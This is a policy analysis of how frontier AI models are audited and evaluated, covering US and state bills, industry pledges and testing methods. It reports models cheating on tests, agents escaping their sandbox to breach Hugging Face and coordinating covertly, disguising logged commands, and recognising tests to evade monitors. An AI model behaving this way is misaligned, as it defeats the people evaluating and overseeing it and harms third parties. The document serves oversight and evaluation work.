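Section 112 of the draft gives the licensing job to the center's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* set out the main steps:

1. The center licenses private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. It can revoke a license if an auditor loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or breaks the rules.
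2. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue hires a licensed auditor within a year of enactment. Audits follow every six months.
3. The developer gives the auditor unredacted documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires, but may set security conditions.
4. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks, and whether the plan is good enough.
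5. The auditor reports to the center and to any state attorney general who has opted in. It can also refer violations to federal and state prosecutors.

The two checks in the fourth step require different skills. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An auditor could confirm from the test logs that the developer ran the tests. To judge whether the tests were hard enough, the auditor would need to understand biology and how to draw out a model's full ability.

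The developer would hire and pay the auditor. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center for 2027 to 2029, and the center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. The center's director could demand an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

The draft soon drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In July, the draft's sponsors put its auditing provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft.

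The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the job of licensing auditors to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security instead of the center's director. It also separates the two checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own plan, but the auditor would not need a license. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the plan is adequate.

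To get a license, an auditor would submit its benchmarks and methods, a way of keeping them current, and the qualifications of its staff. The under secretary would have to find "every element" of that submission adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The bill defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The under secretary would therefore have to judge how likely disasters are, how bad they would be, and how much good the model would do.

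### If a developer ignores the findings

Suppose a licensed auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss someone who splits a weapons project across several accounts, and recommends a fix. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing what it would do, and the auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the under secretary a summary with the auditor's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

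The company could still refuse to make the fix. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, denying access or not replying, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Transformer reported the same gap in the June draft. One clause might let the under secretary close it, because the licensing regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." It is unclear whether the developer or the auditor would have to take the corrective action.

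An auditor's finding would have more force if the company had broken its own plan, because the bill requires developers to follow their published plans and provides for fines and court orders if they don't. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, though the under secretary would write minimum requirements for the plans.

If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend work on the model. The bill provides few options between advice and an emergency order. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

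### Audits under state law

Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Unlike the federal draft, it does not set up a system for licensing and overseeing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Illinois can therefore start audits without first creating a licensing office, but the law makes nobody responsible for screening out incompetent auditors in advance. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make licensed assessments compulsory a year after the under secretary first licensed an auditor with capacity to take a client, so the requirement would never take effect if no auditor qualified.

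California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defense in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act instead requires audits and gives legal protection to the auditors. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405 as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrollment would have helped the public identify auditors, but it wouldn't have shown that their methods work.

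Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system much like the federal one, but the enacted law only directs a state commission to study the idea.

Federal legislation could override these efforts. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers related to third-party audits, which would probably displace the Illinois requirement. Trahan later rewrote the text to let stricter state laws survive, which might preserve the requirement.

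### Why leave testing to the developers

A developer knows things about its model that an outside tester would take months to learn. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model's abilities grow, and remember which earlier versions behaved strangely. The developer also has the computing power to run large tests. If it finds a problem during training, it can change how the model is trained, while a tester who sees only the finished model can do little except report the problem. The developer can also test versions used only inside the company.

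Written rules go out of date quickly in this field, and the FRONTIER Act contains an example. It counts a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations. The under secretary could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the model would fall outside the law until Congress acted, although a developer could choose to test it right away.

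Supporters of voluntary testing also worry about delay. A draft of Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models asked developers to give the government access 90 days before release, but the signed version cut this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites an industry adviser who said Trump put off signing the stricter draft after industry objections, including from David Sacks. Ninety days is a long time for a hospital or software company waiting for a better tool. The delay could also reduce safety if the model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders would have to wait for it too.

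A mistaken test could do more damage than a slow one. An examiner might misread a model's answers or use a faulty test harness that makes a harmless model look dangerous, and officials might then block a useful product. The Commerce Department's block on Mythos and Fable shows that officials can take a model off the market, although the center's tests seem to have played little part in that decision.

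The White House has generally agreed with the developers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been skeptical of putting any strict requirements on companies.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

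The accord describes four layers of control within each company:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
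- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

This is a sensible way to organize a company. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault has somewhere to report it, and the directors would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

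Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have complied with the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. As of November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación.

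### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise to admit embedded evaluators from outside organizations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match it.

An evaluator who works inside a company could learn much more than one who receives a finished model for two weeks. The evaluator could read the internal test results, ask the staff who ran the tests what went wrong, and confirm that the company released the same version it tested. This access would meet many of the requirements for verification without a new law, if the company allowed it in practice.

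However, the companies control that access. The Associated Press reported that they can limit what outside evaluators see and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who hopes to stay may soften a report without being asked, so this power can matter even if a company never dismisses anyone.

Amodei and Altman made their promises in public, so throwing out an evaluator would be embarrassing, but only if outsiders found out. A company could meet the wording of its pledge while keeping an evaluator away from its most important project. The FRONTIER Act would offer better protection, because it would fine a very large developer for refusing reasonable access and require the auditor's report to describe any material limits on what the auditor saw.

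Developers' knowledge of their own models does not guarantee that their controls will work. Hindustan Times cites Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems. The developers deserve credit for disclosing these incidents, but the hacked companies had no say in which safeguards were good enough, which is why others want a check on the developers' judgment.

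### Auditors who depend on their clients

Licensed auditors would also depend on developers for money, a conflict of interest that also exists in financial auditing. The FRONTIER Act deals with this conflict most directly in its rules for the annual check on whether a developer follows its plan. The developer and whoever does the check may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Licensed auditors have the harder job of judging whether the plan is adequate, but the bill leaves most of the details of their conflict-of-interest rules to regulations.

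An auditor paid a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. Only a handful of companies would probably qualify as very large developers under the bill, so losing one client could ruin a small auditing firm. The bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

Supporters can reply that an auditor that goes easy on a client would risk losing its license, and that the government would receive its reports at the same time as the client. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on the auditors' independence and capacity. A stronger remedy would be for the government to assign the auditors and pay them from fees on developers, so that developers could no longer choose who examined them.

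Lawsuits would give auditors little reason to be careful. The bill protects a licensed auditor from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except when the auditor's willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms would accept the work, because one mistake could make them liable for a disaster. But with it, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the license, and that threat is credible only if someone in government can recognize when work is careless.

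### The staff government would still need

The number of government testers could fall under either proposal, because private staff would do the routine tests on each new model. The government would still need people for the following functions:

| Function | With licensed auditors | With voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Judging test methods | Decide who gets, keeps or loses a license | Decide whether published results support a developer's claims |
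| Repeating some tests | Check a sample of auditors' results | Check a sample of developers' results |
| Applying secret knowledge | Test for weapons and cyber dangers that private auditors cannot assess | The same |
| Investigating incidents | Find out whether the auditor missed the problem or the developer ignored it | Find out what happened from what the developer will share |
| Assessing emergencies | Advise the secretary on suspending a model | Advise officials who would have to rely on other powers |
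| Checking independence | Examine auditors' funding and conflicts | Little or none, unless officials rely on the outside evaluators |

The first function requires people with recent experience of testing. An auditor might propose a benchmark that looks difficult but whose answers are already in the model's training data. A lawyer reading the application would probably miss this, but someone who had built such tests would know to check for it. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary set up expert panels to advise on licenses, which could reduce the number of permanent staff needed. Officials would still have to find experts without ties to the developers and decide what to do when the experts disagreed.

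The government would also need access to the model to repeat an auditor's tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary see unredacted reports and their supporting materials, but it does not expressly provide access to the model. The government might therefore need a voluntary agreement to check an auditor's result with its own test. The under secretary could instead order another assessment, but someone in government would have to decide which one to believe if the results differed.

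The bill would need incident investigators because of its rules on revoking licenses. An auditor that approved a model later found to be unsafe could keep its license by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. To apply this rule, an investigator would have to determine what the auditor knew, whether its advice would have worked, and what the developer did afterward. Some of these investigators could also do the emergency work, but they would have to be available immediately, since the auditor's warning may concern a danger only days away.

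The government would not have to hire new people to apply classified knowledge, since the security agencies already have cleared specialists. Private auditors with security clearances could also do some of this work, but the government would still decide which secrets to share and whether the auditors had used them properly.

Under voluntary commitments, the law requires less expertise in government, because no license depends on anyone there understanding a test. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. Its most useful role would be making occasional independent checks and running the tests that need secret knowledge. The government would need fewer testers for this than a full testing agency would, but they would have to be at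 least as skilled as a licensing office's staff, because they would have no licensed auditor's report to start from.

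## What verifying a frontier model involves

Government testers, licensed auditors and developers' own staff would all have to do the same technical work, and its difficulty depends on the claim being checked. Developers make four kinds of claim: that a model can or cannot do something, that its safeguards hold, that it tends to behave well, and that the company followed its own procedures. A tester with enough access to check one kind may be unable to check another.

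### Four kinds of claim

The most valuable forms of access are a model's weights and its reasoning text. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without asking the developer. The reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, is the steps a model writes out before it answers. Some developers, including OpenAI, hide the raw version from customers.

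| Claim | Access | Skills | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | A version without safeguards, the reasoning text, and sometimes the weights | Experts in the subject, and engineers who can build a harness | Large, because hard tasks need long runs and many repeats |
| Whether its safeguards hold | The ordinary interface, exactly as customers get it, and a version without safeguards for comparison | People who are good at getting past safeguards | Modest if people write the attacks, larger if software searches for them |
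| How it tends to behave | The reasoning text, logs of use inside the company, and training records | People who can design realistic situations and interpret transcripts | Very large for rare behaviors |
| Whether the developer followed its procedures | Training records, test logs, incident reports and interviews with staff | Investigators who know how developers train and test models | Small, unless the records include thousands of transcripts |

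Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do. Access to the weights also matters when the concern is theft or open release, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing requests or train it further on a dangerous task. Safeguard test results can go out of date quickly, since the company might later improve a filter or switch one off to save money.

Training records matter for checking claims about a model's behavior because a developer can unintentionally make the model's reasoning text unreliable as evidence. If the developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning text and still act on them. A tester who reads only the finished model's reasoning cannot tell whether this happened.

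Testing a model helps least in verifying claims about a developer's procedures. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has "structured processes" for identifying severe risks from its models. A verifier could confirm this only from the company's records and staff. None of the six tasks NIST lists for the center includes checking American developers' procedures in this way.

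The nonprofit research group METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, had fairly generous access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its harness, and answers to a questionnaire. That is enough to test the model's abilities and learn something about its behavior. METR does not list weights or training records among the materials it received, and it relied mostly on OpenAI's own answers for information about the company's procedures.

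### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation should start from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, and by what steps. One of METR's concerns was that a model could take over AI research from people and improve its successors faster than anyone could check them. METR therefore had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for catastrophic risks.

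Testers can only use a threshold they can measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay, objects that the Critical level depends partly on a "generational" improvement in models, which OpenAI has not defined in a testable way. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that its models can do tasks that take a person two months. This threshold is clearer, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that such a figure can be very hard to determine precisely.

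Experts in the field then design tasks based on the threat. For a biological threat, a virologist could identify the steps where untrained people usually fail and write problems that test those steps without giving away a recipe. For AI research, METR used its existing set of software tasks.

The experts also have to confirm that every task has a solution, which is difficult. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model has to find a way to exploit a known software flaw. The designers unintentionally included some flaws that nobody can exploit in the intended way. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. A tester who counted every failure as a lack of skill would underestimate the models, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat.

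Evaluators also need a human baseline for a score. METR uses the time skilled people take to complete each task. For a claim about weapons, a more useful baseline may be what a novice can do with textbooks and a search engine, because the comparison shows how much the model adds. Suitable people are hard to find for virology but easy to find for puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for experience or ability.

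### The harness can change the score

Once the tasks are ready, testers have to bring out the model's full ability. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can matter. Its games have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results in two harnesses for Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

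Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. These features kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could build on earlier work.

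The two figures also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning set to "none," it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid, but for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model is tested under the same conditions. For a safety test, the higher score matters more, since an attacker would use whatever memory features made the model work best. A government tester using only the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra failed more than a third of the benchmark, when it could do nearly all of it.

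OpenAI had already pointed out the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the lower figure came from the Standard harness and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. Astra did improve greatly on the older model, but the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

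An outside tester often needs the developer's help to choose a good harness, which is why the setup guide METR received from OpenAI was useful. But the developer has little reason to help if a high score would delay its product. A tester can partly guard against this by trying several harnesses and reporting the best result along with the others.

### How many runs a test needs

A model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so testers repeat their tasks. The number of repeats matters most when they are looking for something rare. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that a single run shows nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all show nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the tester has to bring that second number down to 0.05, which takes

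n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs. If p is 1%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or just over 298, so the tester needs 299 runs. The number grows quickly for rarer behaviors:

| How often the behavior occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A useful approximation is 3 divided by p. Rare behaviors are worth testing for because companies use models so heavily. If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, a behavior that occurred once in 10,000 runs would occur about 100 times a day.

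The same arithmetic limits what a result of zero failures can establish. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. The difference is so large that the improvement is probably real. But at 95% confidence, zero failures in 100 runs would rule out only rates above about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs would rule out rates above about 0.3%. A verifier would therefore need to know the number of runs, and would want to confirm that both models ran without safeguards.

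The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating a few tasks many times breaks this assumption. If one task in 100 triggers the behavior every time and the other 99 never do, the behavior occurs in 1% of runs across all tasks. A tester who picks ten tasks at random and runs each 30 times has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including a triggering task, even though the total of 300 runs looks like enough. Repeating the same tasks more times won't raise that chance.

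Runs can also affect one another directly. In OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did, so treating the runs as 1,200 independent observations would have badly overstated the evidence.

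The formula also assumes that the test runs are representative, meaning that they resemble the situations in which people will use the model. The agents' messages in July show why this matters. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that its models had never solved. A tester who had removed every unsolved task, as good practice for measuring ability suggests, would have seen much less of the behavior. But customers also give models impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

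### Reading the transcripts

After the runs, testers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, to check that each success was real. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this step. METR reports a model's ability as a "50% time horizon," which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

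GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used early submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
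|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, because the estimate lies beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

When a model takes a shortcut, counting the attempt as a failure penalizes the model even though it might have solved the task if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding such attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it did not do, although finding a hidden weakness in a test is also a skill that matters in cybersecurity.

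The choice affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have put it far ahead of both. The technical choices that statisticians usually argue about made little difference by comparison. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

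METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have found a different rate.

Reading transcripts is slow. For their investigation of the July incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent being recorded had disguised some of its actions by making the transcript show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small, but a tester should still keep a separate log that the model cannot access.

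### From a score to a judgment about risk

Finally, someone has to decide what the results mean outside the test. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level. Because it distrusted the time horizon, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but it makes the conclusion depend more on information from the company being tested.

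A high score may exaggerate the danger if the task leaves out the hardest practical steps, such as obtaining materials or keeping a culture alive. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals. It does not claim that Astra's near-perfect score proves general intelligence. If real attackers have more time than the testers did, or can use several models together, a low score may understate the danger.

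A useful report therefore has to state, along with the score, which version of the model the testers used, in which harness, with how many runs and what budget, and how they scored doubtful cases. It also has to explain how those results led to the judgment about risk, so that another expert can disagree with a particular step.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed evaluation may not show how a model behaves elsewhere, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and expects that future models may learn to hide misbehavior from those who monitor them.

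Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognizes 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Testers will then see the misbehavior in only 0.1% of runs, and will need 2,995 runs instead of 299 for the same chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognizes every test, no number of runs will be enough. More realistic tests help, but testers can't easily tell how often the model still recognizes them, because it can do so without any sign in its written output.

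A model's beliefs about a test can affect its behavior even when they are wrong. Many agents in the July tests already had a string that the scorer would have accepted. OpenAI had not built a check on how they obtained the string, but the agents thought the scorer had one and spent days trying to fool it.

The best defense so far is to read the reasoning text for signs of what a model is trying to do. A model's monitorability is how well this works on it. In tests on its own models and several from other companies, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring its actions and final answers. Most of the reasoning models it tested were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. But by November 2026, OpenAI reported that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable.

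This makes good behavior harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would be unsure whether training had removed them or had taught the model to avoid detection. Finding out requires "deep access to internal systems," which a tester who receives only a finished model does not have.

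### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident shows that models can cause serious harm before anyone plans to release them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. Agents escaped from their isolated test computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. METR found that about 700 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to cheat on the test by finding out how the scorer worked.

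The model mostly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) stated that it had never intended to release the prototype, and that it shut the model down and encrypted it afterward. A rule requiring testing before public release would therefore not have covered the prototype, although it was dangerous enough to harm another company. Trump's June 2026 order and Josh Gottheimer's bill both provide for government access before a developer shares or releases a model, a stage this prototype would never have reached.

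The first signs appeared during training, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store on May 12 and another reached the internet without permission on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. When OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, the leaders responsible did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing, but within days the agents found another way out.

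METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before the alert, and listed OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" among the reassuring signs. METR judged fairly from what OpenAI shared, but it could not check whether the right people were acting on what the monitoring found, which only logs and interviews could have shown.

Pre-deployment testing had some value here. METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, and some GPT-5.6 Sol agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a test of one model on ordinary tasks could hardly have shown what would happen when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some on impossible tasks.

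Checks during training and internal testing would have been more likely to catch the problem early. They might still have failed, because OpenAI's own staff had full access and missed the significance of what they saw. After the incident, METR called on AI companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder.

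The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows what verification might take. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own response, so the researchers could explain how the agents behaved in July but could not determine whether the company had followed its procedures in May and June.

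### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that could apply long before a model's release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits for their models and not cross them until they can monitor models better. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in a November 30 blog post, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would use perplexity and other evaluations to set the limits. To cross the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

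Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* gives the standard definition, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The average of their negative logarithms is about 0.69, and exp(0.69) is 2. On average, then, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower value means better predictions.

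OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is that average. On its main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens with GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 with the recent model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

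An outside verifier would need several things to confirm a reported value:

- **The right model.** OpenAI measures the base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before the company teaches it to follow instructions. The verifier would need its weights, or an interface that returns the probability of every token, along with training records showing that the company's products come from that model.
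- **The test text.** OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it held out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes. The verifier would need to see this text and check that no copies of it had reached the training data, because a model can predict text it has memorized almost perfectly.
- **The method.** The verifier would need to know the base of the logarithm, how much earlier text the model could see, and how the company divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 400 tokens and another into 300, the first will have a lower average even when both give the whole passage the same probability.

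The calculation takes much less computation than training, because the model only has to process the test text once. Comparing models from different companies is harder. A verifier could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, and use text written after all the models finished training. The choice of text also matters, since a model may predict code well and legal documents badly, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures the fit separately for 546 domains of text.

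Developers under a limit would also have a reason to make a model's perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could be extremely capable. A company would presumably try something subtler. A verifier could check for this by training the model briefly on ordinary text and seeing whether its perplexity drops suspiciously fast, but that again requires the weights or the developer's cooperation.

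Even an accurate perplexity value leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

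Ivanov tried to measure how much progress the limit would miss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, partly because companies would put more effort into other kinds of training once the limit stopped them from improving the base model.

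Perplexity would therefore work better as one of several triggers for closer inspection than as a limit on its own, and OpenAI proposes using it with other evaluations. Its main advantage is that developers can measure it during training, even for models they never intend to release. A perplexity rule would have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident if the prototype's perplexity had been low enough.

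The monitoring requirement would be harder to verify than the perplexity value. A verifier would need the raw reasoning text and a set of runs in which the model is known to have misbehaved, to measure how many the developer's monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. A good score on known kinds of misbehavior might not carry over to new ones. After the July incident, OpenAI made its monitor better at finding what the agents had done, but it did so with hindsight.

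Pachocki suggests that the milestone could be a successor to today's method of monitoring models' reasoning text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that Reuters found his proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until developers agree on those points, a verifier could confirm that a model had reached the limit, but not that its developer was ready to go past it.

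## What government testers have found

Government testing is most useful when it finds something that a developer missed or did not disclose, and the public record includes examples of both. The Commerce Department's center found a way to break into an OpenAI product. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), got a far more worrying result for OpenAI's flagship model than OpenAI had published. But the center has published much less than UK AISI about American models, which makes its work on them harder to judge.

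### Early joint tests and a weakness in ChatGPT Agent

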